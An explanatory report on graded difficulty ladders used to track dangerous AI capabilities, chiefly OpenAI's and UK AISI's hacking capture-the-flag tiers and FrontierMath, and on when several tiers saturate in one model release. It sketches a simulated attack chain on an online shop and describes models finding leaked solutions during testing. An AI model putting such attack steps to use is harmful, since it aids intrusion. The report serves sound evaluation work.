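# When One AI Model Generation Saturates Several Difficulty Tiers at Once

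## Graded task ladders and the warning they are meant to give

A graded ladder is a set of test tasks arranged in tiers of rising difficulty, from those a beginner could manage to those that require an experienced professional. AI developers and government institutes use such ladders to track how potentially dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, grow from one AI model to the next. Success on the lower tiers should warn people while the top tier is still out of reach, but this depends on models mastering the tiers one at a time. If one new model goes from poor to near-perfect scores on several tiers at once, the lower tiers provide no earlier warning than the top one.

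Developers and governments test AI models because the same skill can be used to help or to harm. A model that finds software flaws can help programmers fix them, but it can also help attackers exploit them first. Nobody can tell what a finished model can do from its design, so testers have to give it tasks and observe how it performs. Since 2023, leading companies have tied such tests to written commitments about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the idea, lists twelve developers with such policies.

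Governments can also use the results to prepare for new capabilities. The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know of or expect a capability and when malicious actors can put it to practical use. During that time, a government can tighten rules and press companies to fix their defences.

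### From a feared harm to an alarm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks, shows the reasoning behind a ladder most clearly. Google's staff start with a harm, such as a cyber attack with severe effects, and trace the foreseeable ways a model could help cause it. They then work out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. That set defines a "Critical Capability Level", the danger level that everything below it prepares for.

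OpenAI reasons in much the same way but specifies how severe the harm must be. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks a capability most closely only if, among other conditions, testers can measure it. For hacking, a model reaches "High", the lower of the framework's two danger levels, roughly when it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. OpenAI has since placed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at that level.

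A danger level is too broad to test directly, so evaluators break it into skills. To steal data from a company's network, for example, an attacker has to survey it, exploit a weakness, steal passwords and move from machine to machine towards the data. Evaluators can write tasks that test each skill alone or several together. The tasks are still stand-ins for real attacks, and OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies for the threshold.

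Easier tasks let evaluators track progress toward the danger level. If every task were at that level, every model would score zero until one succeeded, and a zero would not show whether a model was a month or ten years away. A model that solves beginners' tasks and fails the rest has a position on the ladder, and comparing it with the next model's position shows how fast models are approaching the danger level.

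Google sets an "alert threshold" below the danger level, which a model should trigger if it might reach the danger level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" are scores, chosen beforehand, which suggest that a model may already have reached the danger level. OpenAI's advance notice comes instead from a separate commitment to start work on safeguards once a system looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal ruling.

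An alarm in either scheme starts an investigation. OpenAI may order "deep dives", which can include attacks by human experts and studies by outside testers. At Google, specialists judge how close the model is to the dangerous level of capability. If they find it is still far off and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. These judgements are harder for hacking, because defenders want the same capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says firms must weigh the benefits to defenders when they set thresholds and choose safeguards.

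Developers need the warning time to prepare safeguards. They have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, train the model to refuse harmful requests, set up monitoring of its users, and then check that a determined attacker cannot get round these measures. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and even during development for a model at the level above, "Critical". A ladder's value as a warning therefore depends on its lead time, the interval between its first alarm and the arrival of the capability it warns of.

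### Two ladders for hacking

Both OpenAI's ladder and AISI's consist mainly of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). A CTF is a hacking exercise in which the player must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system. In a typical web task, the flag is on a machine that runs faulty software, and the player must exploit a service open to the network, run code on the machine and retrieve the flag. A computer can check the answer, so the test is easy to repeat on every new model.

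OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), a safety document for those two models, describes a set of more than 100 publicly available CTFs. They cover web attacks, reverse engineering (working out what a program does to find its weak point), attacks on running programs, cryptography, and a miscellaneous group. An in-house security expert sorted them into three difficulty tiers by judging whether each needed high-school, collegiate or professional knowledge and skill. The high-school tier is harder than its name suggests, because OpenAI required most of its tasks, and all tasks in the higher tiers, to have solutions that chain at least two exploitation steps and can't be copied from a textbook.

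AISI defines its four tiers by the experience a human would need. The table shows AISI's description of each tier and how many tasks the tier has in the 70-task set that AISI keeps for comparing models across years. The full suite had 96 tasks as of July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Difficulty tier | The person whose skill sets the level | Tasks, of 70 |
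|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical background, as a data analyst does, but little or no knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years of security work; comparable to an opportunistic cyber criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years, or a specialist in one area, such as a ransomware developer | 19 |
| Expert | At least 10 years, with deep knowledge of both attack and defence | 8 |

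OpenAI's tasks are public, so it reports results only for models without web access, to prevent them from looking up the answers. A model could still have seen a published solution in training. AISI's tasks are private, which lowers that risk, but its top tier, expert, has only eight tasks. If one of them goes from never solved to always solved, the tier's score rises by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a task on the apprentice tier.

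Even a hard CTF tests a skill more or less in isolation. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute also said that CTFs are unrealistic and represent defensive monitoring poorly. Both organisations therefore added cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

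One of OpenAI's ranges imitates a small online shop. The attacker starts with control of one machine and finds a server for building and releasing software that requires no password. That server holds the administrator's login for the shop's website. From the site's control panel, the attacker plants a small program, uses it to read the credentials for the shop's cloud storage, and takes the sensitive files kept there. None of these steps is new to security specialists. The difficulty is finding the weak points without being told where they are and ordering the steps correctly.

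OpenAI runs the exercise under three conditions, giving the model the goal alone, a rough plan, or part of the solution in code. This also grades models by how much help they need, since a model that needs only the plan is closer to independence than one that needs the code. AISI measures how far along the chain a model gets.

Both approaches give partial credit, which a flag at the end of a long attack would not. But AISI's ranges, as it described them in July 2026, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so completing one is evidence only about attacks on weakly defended networks.

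### What happens in a test run

A language model on its own only produces text, so to attack a machine it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, OpenAI's scaffold for CTFs lets the model run commands on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools, and see the output. On long attacks, the record of past commands outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Some scaffolds then use compaction, which replaces earlier work with a summary so the model can continue.

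Each attempt also has a limit, usually a token budget, which caps the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). In spring 2026, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower tiers, 50 million on the two upper tiers and 100 million on the ranges, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Other evaluators cap the number of turns, the hours or the money spent.

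A low token cap most affects the tiers with the longest tasks, where a failure may only mean that the run ended too soon. Across the hacking and software tasks in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens a model needed rose with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. The cap can change the conclusion about what a model can do. In an illustration from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens reaches 30% with 50 million.

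A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, which evaluators usually estimate by averaging over repeats. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. A task that the model solves one time in ten adds 0.10 to the expected number of solved tasks under pass@1 and about 0.72 under pass@12.

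OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each CTF and reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, while AISI averages the success rate over its repeats, usually five or ten. The same percentage would therefore mean different things on the two ladders even if their tasks were identical. Pass@12 better reflects the danger from an attacker who can retry unnoticed and at little expense. The average success rate is more relevant when a failure would alert the victim, because the attacker may then get only one try.

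Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. AISI once spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of an agent, and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the underlying model. Evaluators do this because a determined attacker would. OpenAI tries to approximate what such an attacker could get from a model by using the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method.

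Difficulty tiers are coarse, so some evaluators add a continuous measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR commonly uses 50%, and AISI also uses 80%. Evaluators plot a model's success against the time each task takes a human, fit a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI expects Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, to succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in its suite. The human times are partly guesswork, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.

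### Climbing in order, and slowly enough

Graded task ladders give a warning only if models climb the tiers one after another, and slowly enough for people to respond. Google DeepMind (2024) came close to stating this assumption when it announced the first version of the framework. It said it would run its early-warning tests often enough to be warned before a model reached a danger level.

Both ladders rank tasks by how hard people find them, but a model may not acquire skills in the order a person does. A student learns to exploit simple flaws before subtle ones, and years of experience separate AISI's apprentice tier from its expert tier. AISI cautions that AI systems struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, and easily complete others that humans find hard. If the same skill limits a model on both the practitioner and expert tiers, improving that skill can raise both scores together.

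For the alarm to give enough warning, the time models take to get from the alarm level to the danger level must be longer than the gap between tests plus the time needed to build safeguards. Google may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress suggests that the safety buffer is too small. It can also test unfinished versions during development, which divides a large step between releases into smaller ones. But if a developer tests only finished models and its newest one passes both levels, it learns of both at the same time.

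## What counts as several tiers saturating at once

Several difficulty tiers saturate at once when scores on at least two of them rise from low to near the highest attainable score between one tested model and its successor. Those tiers then no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. A multi-tier jump also requires a large rise on two or more tiers in a single step, but the scores can stop well short of the maximum.

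Applying words like "low", "near" and "large" requires numbers, and any numbers will be somewhat arbitrary. It is reasonable to require that each tier start below half the attainable score and end within a tenth of it. To count as a jump, each tier should rise by at least 20 percentage points. On a tier as small as AISI's expert tier, the rise should also come from at least three tasks, since one or two are weak evidence of a new level of skill.

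### Why the definition has four parts

A large leap on a single test isn't enough, because the concern is that lower tiers will give no warning of higher ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports such a leap on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 99.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, had scored under 20%. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, which may explain some of the difference. The score went from low to saturated in one release, but OpenAI reports only an overall score for ARC-AGI-3, with no lower tier that could have given warning.

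Evaluators partly decide how many tiers there are. If they split a set of tasks into ten narrow bands, scores on two neighbouring bands will often rise together, which means little if humans find those bands about equally hard. A rise across AISI's apprentice and expert tiers means much more, since they are separated by at least seven years of human experience.

The tiers' scores have to start low, because evaluators can already see a skill developing once a tier's score is near 50%. OpenAI also tests recall over long texts in two length bands. From Sol to Astra, the score rose from 91.5% to 100% on texts of up to about 512,000 tokens, and from 73.8% to 96.3% on texts up to twice that length. Both bands ended at or near the ceiling after one release, but evaluators could tell from Sol's scores, if not earlier, that the skill was well advanced. What counts as low depends on the evaluator's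 alarm threshold. If the threshold is 30%, a tier that rises from 40% to 95% doesn't count, because its score had passed the threshold before the rise.

The third requirement, an end near the ceiling, is hard to check because the ceiling can be below 100%. Some tasks have faulty descriptions or can't be solved. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adjusts for this in two hacking tests. In CyberGym, a model has to make a program crash by using a known flaw. Epoch found that about 5% of the 1,507 descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum. ExploitGym is harder because the model has to use a known flaw to take control of the program. Its creators estimated that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow this, and Epoch set the ceiling at 65%. A score of 60% on ExploitGym would look mediocre,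 but it would be about 92% of the estimated maximum.

These ceilings are estimates too. Epoch AI suspects that its 95% cap for CyberGym is still too high and that models have essentially saturated the test. People can also mistake the limits of current models for the limits of a test. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled many runs by several models to estimate how much of the mathematics benchmark they could solve between them. A later model can exceed that estimate because it only covers what those models could solve.

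The last requirement is that the climb happens between one tested model and the next. A "generation" is too loose a unit for this, because it can mean a new base model, an existing one with further training, or just a different checkpoint (a copy saved at some point in training). Even checkpoints with the same name can differ a lot. Epoch AI found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 was much stronger. Someone who tested only the April version would have seen one large step instead of two smaller ones.

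It is therefore safer to count each tested version as a separate model and compare it with the same developer's previous one under the same conditions. Even then, a change in tools can look like a change in the model. In Epoch AI's pooled runs, ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Tests of early versions can also underestimate a model. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), both government institutes, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1, it had trouble calling its tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their scaffold to compensate and warned that an updated version might perform differently.

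### Two hacking tests that filled gradually

Scores on Cybench rose from near zero to saturation without an abrupt jump. Researchers at Stanford University built the benchmark from 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. Human teams solved some tasks in under ten minutes, while the hardest took expert teams nearly 25 hours, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026).

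AI World puts the best score in 2024 at 12.5%, by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet later reached about 17%, and successive releases in the company's Opus 4 series scored in the 60s, 70s and 90s. Anthropic had already declared the benchmark saturated, because Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task when given 30 attempts, before Mythos Preview solved all 40 tasks at pass@1. Mythos Preview added only the last few points of a rise that took about two years.

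Other results fall inside the widest gap in this history, between 17% and the 60s, which could otherwise conceal a large step. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 solved 35% of Cybench at pass@1 and 45% at pass@10. The best of the older models they tested alongside it scored 30% and 35%. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored half as much as o1, probably more because of differences in the test set-ups than in the models. US AISI had fixed bugs in some tasks, and it gave each model 100 messages per attempt and a full set of hacking tools.

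Cybench also has no tiers in its usual form. Its headline score pools all 40 tasks, so it doesn't show whether a ten-task gain came from one level of difficulty or several. An evaluator could sort the tasks into bands by how long the first human team took to solve them, and score each band separately. The bands would be rough, because team sizes differed between competitions and one competition's times covered only its top eight teams.

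The apprentice tier of the British institute's ladder is a clearer case of fast but gradual progress. In AISI's tests, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. Their success rate rose by roughly 2 percentage points a month, and AISI studied more than 30 systems over that period. The best models still failed about half the time in 2025, so the tier would not count as saturated even if a single model had produced the whole rise.

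An ordinary new release can match the best older model on one difficulty tier and do worse on another, as o1 did. On the 47 hacking tasks that the British team used at the time, o1 solved 46% of the apprentice tasks at pass@10, the same as the best older model. On the easier technical non-expert tier, it solved 79%, compared with 90% for the best older model.

Progress was gradual, but models began to succeed at higher tiers before they had finished lower ones. AISI saw the first success on a top-tier (expert) task in 2025, when the best models still failed about half of their attempts at second-tier (apprentice) tasks.

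### FrontierMath, release by release

The definition is harder to apply to FrontierMath, because scores on its top tier rose very quickly. Epoch AI built the benchmark from several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch publishes one joint score for Tiers 1–3, so in practice the benchmark has two measurable tiers.

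The first well-known leap came in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 with a FrontierMath result it had measured itself. This can't have been a multi-tier jump, since Epoch added Tier 4 only in July 2025. Epoch's own results for o3 also differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests this may be because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, used more computation, or tested a different selection of problems (180, where Epoch later used 290).

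Models could solve almost none of Tier 4 when it appeared. Epoch AI measured 2% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, although network and API errors affected 8 of that run's 48 problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%, along with 38% on Tiers 1–3. By then Epoch had raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens.

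The biggest single step on the original Tier 4 came next. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 12 points above the previous best. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, but earlier models had already solved 11 of them at least once, so the number of Tier 4 problems that any AI had ever solved rose only from 13 to 17. Much of the gain came from one model solving, in a single run, problems that several different models had solved before.

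OpenAI's standard models improved in smaller steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* and *Introducing GPT-5.5* together cover four releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and neither tier's score rose by as much as 13 points between consecutive releases. Allowing more attempts raised scores about as much as a new model did. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 27.1% on Tier 4, while Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% when the model had ten attempts at each problem (pass@10).

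OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of its problems and solutions, which might have raised its models' scores. Epoch AI checked this with GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch had withheld. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the visible problems and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

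In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. It released a revised version on June 12, documented in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. Scores from before and after the revision are not comparable, as the table shows for the two models that appear in both halves.

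| Model | Version of the test | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Original | 31.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | Original | 40.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Original | 47.6% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 51.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Revised | 34% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Revised | 67% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Revised | 66% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | Revised | – | about 75% |
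| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | – | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | – | 97.6% |

GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score roughly doubled between the original and revised tests with no change to the model, though different settings may account for part of the increase. Comparing its original score with Claude Fable 5's revised score would suggest a leap of more than 50 points. When both models are scored on the revised test, the gap is 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

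One step in the table does qualify as a multi-tier jump. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* compares that model (February 2026) with Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The Tier 4 score rose from 5% to 27%, or from about 2 to 11 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Another score, apparently for Tiers 1–3, rose from 34% to 66%. Both scores started low and gained more than 20 points, but neither ended near the ceiling.

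This jump would have surprised someone who followed only Anthropic's models, but GPT-5.2 had already reached much the same scores in December. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists a model that OpenAI released in October 2025 at 56% and 20%, so GPT-5.2 added only 11 and 12 points. A developer's scores can therefore jump on several tiers at once while it is catching up with a rival. Such a jump matters just as much for the developer's own safeguards, but it gives governments little new to react to.

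Claude Fable 5 comes closer to full saturation. Its Tier 4 score is 61 points above that of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in between, so the gain did not come in a single release. Scores on Tiers 1–3 were also not low before Fable 5. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.2 on both tiers of the original test, which suggests that it would have scored above 67% on the revised Tiers 1–3. The new result is that Fable 5's scores on the two tiers were level, whereas Opus 4.6 had scored 39 points lower on Tier 4 than on the easier problems. The tiers still ranked problems by how hard mathematicians found them, but that ranking no longer predicted where the model would fail.

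GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4 in September 2026, as OpenAI says, solving 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%). But GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 83.0%, so the gain was under 15 points, and OpenAI gave no score for Tiers 1–3. No step on FrontierMath meets the full definition, even though scores on its hardest tier rose from 2% to 97.6% in about fourteen months, across two versions of the test.

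### Passing the experts without climbing a ladder

In biology, reports of rapid progress usually compare models with human experts, which is a different milestone from saturation. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique, and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38%. Models were well below that score in 2022 and passed it in early 2024. By 2025 they were about 60% above it, with a score of roughly 61%, so a model can do much better than experts without coming close to the maximum score.

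The questions also form a single pool with one human baseline rather than ordered tiers, so a model that passes the baseline has not moved through easier tiers on the way. Models reached AISI's benchmarks for its other biology tests at different times. They first beat experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024, first wrote workable laboratory protocols in late 2024, and first beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025. But these are separate skills, and AISI does not rank them as steps towards a single danger level.

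The closest thing to a set of difficulty tiers is a task on designing plasmids, rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. The easy variant gives the model database keys for the DNA sequences it needs, while the hard one requires it to work out which sequences to look for. By 2025 models could find the sequences even from high-level instructions, but they still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. They had beaten PhD-level experts on the question set more than a year earlier.

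## OpenAI's three tiers of hacking tasks, 2024 to 2025

The clearest case of scores rising on several tiers at once comes from OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model without reasoning training, solved about a fifth of the high-school tasks and almost none of the harder ones. Eleven months after GPT-4o, OpenAI released o3, which solved more than half of the tasks on every tier. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once across its attempts.

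| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% | 172 tasks; 10 attempts; up to 30 rounds of tool use |
| o1-preview | 50% | 25% | 16% | Earlier revision of the o3-mini task set |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Earlier revision of the o3-mini task set |
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Over 100 tasks; 12 attempts; up to 60 rounds of tool use |
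| Deep research | 82% | 55% | 47% | Over 100 tasks; pass@12 from 16 attempts; no web access; no stated cap on tool use |
| o4-mini | 80% | 55% | 41% | As for deep research |
| o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% | As for deep research |

OpenAI allowed more attempts and more tool use per attempt in the fourth row than in the first. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o had ten attempts at each task, with up to 30 rounds of tool use in each attempt. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from January 2025, lists limits of 12 attempts and 60 rounds.

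The two extra attempts explain little of the rise. If *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, going from ten attempts to 12 raises the chance of at least one success by (1 − *p*)^10 − (1 − *p*)^12. This is at most about 0.067, so the extra attempts add no more than 7 percentage points to a tier's expected score. Doubling the rounds of tool use could matter more, because a long attack may need more than 30 commands.

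Before testing o3-mini, OpenAI also fixed start-up problems and other bugs in less than 10% of the tasks. OpenAI's *deep research system card* says that the scores of GPT-4o and o1 may be too low because they come from older versions. If these fixes were spread evenly across the tiers, they would change each tier's score by less than 10 points, whereas o3 scored 43, 55 and 46 points higher than o1 on the three tiers.

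The o1 baseline is uncertain because OpenAI describes deep research's collegiate score as nearly three times o1's, but deep research's 55% is more than four times o1's 13%. The company may have been comparing it with a different version of o1. If o1's collegiate score were about 20%, it would still be nearly 50 points below o3's.

### What OpenAI credited for the gain

GPT-4o often started with a reasonable plan and could correct mistakes in its code. But OpenAI found that the model often stuck with a failing strategy, missed the key insight a task required, or carried out its plan badly. It also printed large files that filled its context window.

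OpenAI trained the o-series models, which began with o1-preview, to reason at length before they answer. It used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to good results. According to OpenAI, models trained this way learn to recognise their mistakes and try different strategies, whereas GPT-4o had often failed to change strategy. But the first reasoning models made limited progress on the harder tasks. The final o1 scored lower than o1-preview on every tier, and o3-mini reached only 21% on the upper two.

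OpenAI attributes the much larger gain of o3 and o4-mini to better tool use and the ability to use long runs. Its other tests support the explanation about tool use. In the simulated online shop, earlier models sometimes failed to read the partial solution code testers had given them. The two new models stayed focused on the goal and correctly ran complex commands through a connection to another machine.

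One OpenAI test asks models to reproduce code changes made by the company's staff. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini did badly on it because the model followed instructions poorly and made mistakes in the format for calling tools. These problems can make a model fail both easy and hard hacking tasks that it could otherwise solve.

Model size doesn't seem to explain the gain. o3-mini and o4-mini are both among OpenAI's smaller models and were released less than three months apart, yet o4-mini scored 19 points higher on the high-school tier, 34 points higher on the collegiate tier and 20 points higher on the professional tier.

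OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not test it by changing one factor at a time. The benefit of long runs also depends on how long the testers let a model run. They stopped o3-mini after 60 rounds of tool use, and OpenAI mentions no such limit for o3. If the testers allowed o3 more rounds, part of its gain came from the test conditions.

### An intermediate step in February 2025

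Between o3-mini and o3, OpenAI also tested deep research, an assistant that searches the web and writes reports using an early version of o3. Without web access, it solved 82% of the high-school tasks, 55% of the collegiate tasks and 47% of the professional ones.

Most of the rise had therefore happened by February. Deep research gained 21, 34 and 26 points over o3-mini, and o3 added only 7, 13 and 12 points in April. The rise looks like a single leap when o1 is compared directly with o3, but if every tested version counts as a separate model, the multi-tier jump came with deep research.

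In response to the February result, OpenAI rated deep research "Medium" for cybersecurity, the second-lowest of the four risk levels it used at the time. No earlier model had received that rating, and OpenAI had rated o3-mini "Low" only weeks before. The company also said it would expand its set of CTFs and build a cyber range, partly because deep research had done so well on the existing tasks. The first range scenarios were ready for o3 in April.

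Deep research scored even higher with web access, at 92%, 91% and 70%, but OpenAI found many attempts in which the model had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in published solutions to the same task. Taken at face value, these scores would put the two lower tiers within 10 percentage points of the maximum, which no other result in this series does for more than one tier.

To measure the effect, OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found such help. Some tasks then had fewer than 12 attempts left, so OpenAI compared success rates for single attempts (pass@1) instead.

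| Deep research with web access, pass@1 | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 62.9% | 56.8% | 29.6% |
| Without attempts that found hints or solutions | 59.1% | 39% | 17.7% |

After this correction, the scores with and without web access were within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that the apparent benefit of browsing came mainly from answers found online. Before the correction, web access had added 10 points at pass@12 on the high-school tier, 36 on the collegiate tier and 23 on the professional tier. Leaked answers can therefore raise scores on several tiers at once without any gain in hacking skill.

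The model was also unreliable on hard tasks. According to the corrected figures, it succeeded in about 18% of its attempts on the professional tier, although it solved 47% of those tasks at least once when it had 12 attempts and no web access.

### How o3 compares with the definition

o3 made a multi-tier jump over o1, which scored below 50% on each of the three tiers. o3 scored more than 40 percentage points higher on every tier. These gains probably represent enough tasks to be meaningful. If OpenAI divided 100 tasks evenly among the three tiers, a 43-point gain on one tier would be about 14 tasks.

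But o3 did not saturate several tiers at once. Its high-school score of 89% is one point below the definition's 90% threshold, which is close enough to call near the ceiling, especially if a few tasks are faulty. Its collegiate and professional scores are 22 and 31 points below the threshold, respectively.

Scores on the collegiate tier rose little before scores on the professional tier did. GPT-4o scored 0% on the collegiate tasks and 1% on the professional ones, o1 scored 13% on both, and o3-mini scored 21% on both. Among these early models, only o1-preview did clearly better on the collegiate tasks. The professional tasks were no harder for most of these models, even though OpenAI's security expert had judged that they required more knowledge and skill.

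That left the high-school tier as the one clearly easier step, but OpenAI noted in January 2025 that it did not use the high-school tasks in any risk evaluation. It had also waived its usual requirement for non-trivial exploitation on them. Its risk judgements depended on the other two tiers, where scores mostly rose together.

OpenAI ruled that o3 and o4-mini were below its High danger level because neither model had succeeded on enough of the professional tasks and neither could complete a cyber range without partial solution code.

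Pattern Labs, a security company that tested both models for OpenAI, also found a clear limit using its own easy, medium and hard challenges. o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. o4-mini solved 14 easy challenges, 9 medium ones and no hard ones. Four hard challenges are too few to locate the limit precisely, but the results show that a model could pass half of OpenAI's professional tier and still fail every challenge that another evaluator considered hard.

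OpenAI saw some strategic planning from the newer model, but it sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and changed its whole approach, whereas GPT-4o had often kept to a failing strategy. The newer model could not reliably tell how much progress it had made.

### What happened to the ladder after o3

OpenAI replaced the task set in July 2025, three months after it released o3. According to *chatgpt agent*, OpenAI's system card for an assistant that can operate a computer, the new set has more recent tasks and a better balance of task types across the tiers. OpenAI also removed tasks that were trivial or did not test meaningful hacking skills. OpenAI describes the new set as significantly harder, with models scoring roughly 30–50% lower.

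OpenAI reran o3 and o4-mini on the new tasks to compare them fairly with ChatGPT Agent. ChatGPT Agent did slightly better than the older models on the collegiate tier and slightly worse on the other two. Without the reruns, its lower scores could have looked like a large loss of skill.

OpenAI dropped the high-school tier from its reports in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, explains that those tasks had become too easy to indicate much about cybersecurity risk. This reason differs from saturation, because a test can still separate strong models from weak ones even if a perfect score wouldn't indicate dangerous ability.

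OpenAI had also started to use the lower tiers for training. Because anyone who downloads a model can train it further, the company trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as good at hacking as it could make it. The training material included high-school and collegiate CTFs, so OpenAI left that version out of its collegiate results. Even with this training, it scored 3 points below o3, the best general model, on the professional tier, which had the hardest tasks.

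By November 2025, OpenAI had dropped every tier except the professional one. In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which covers a programming model, OpenAI attributes the change to rising capabilities and its investment in more rigorous tests. It now used the professional CTFs alongside the cyber range and CVE-Bench, a public test in which models find and exploit real flaws in web applications. Each test covers a different skill, and OpenAI considers excellent results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

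At the same time, OpenAI stopped grading its cyber range scenarios by difficulty. In August it had sorted them into "light" and "medium", but in November it reported a separate pass or fail for each one. The separate results show more clearly which skills a model has, but they no longer rank the scenarios as steps towards a danger level.

OpenAI probably lost little early warning by dropping the collegiate tier, since that tier's scores had mostly risen at the same time as the professional tier's. The larger loss was that nobody can extend the table above past April 2025, because later scores come from a different set of tasks.

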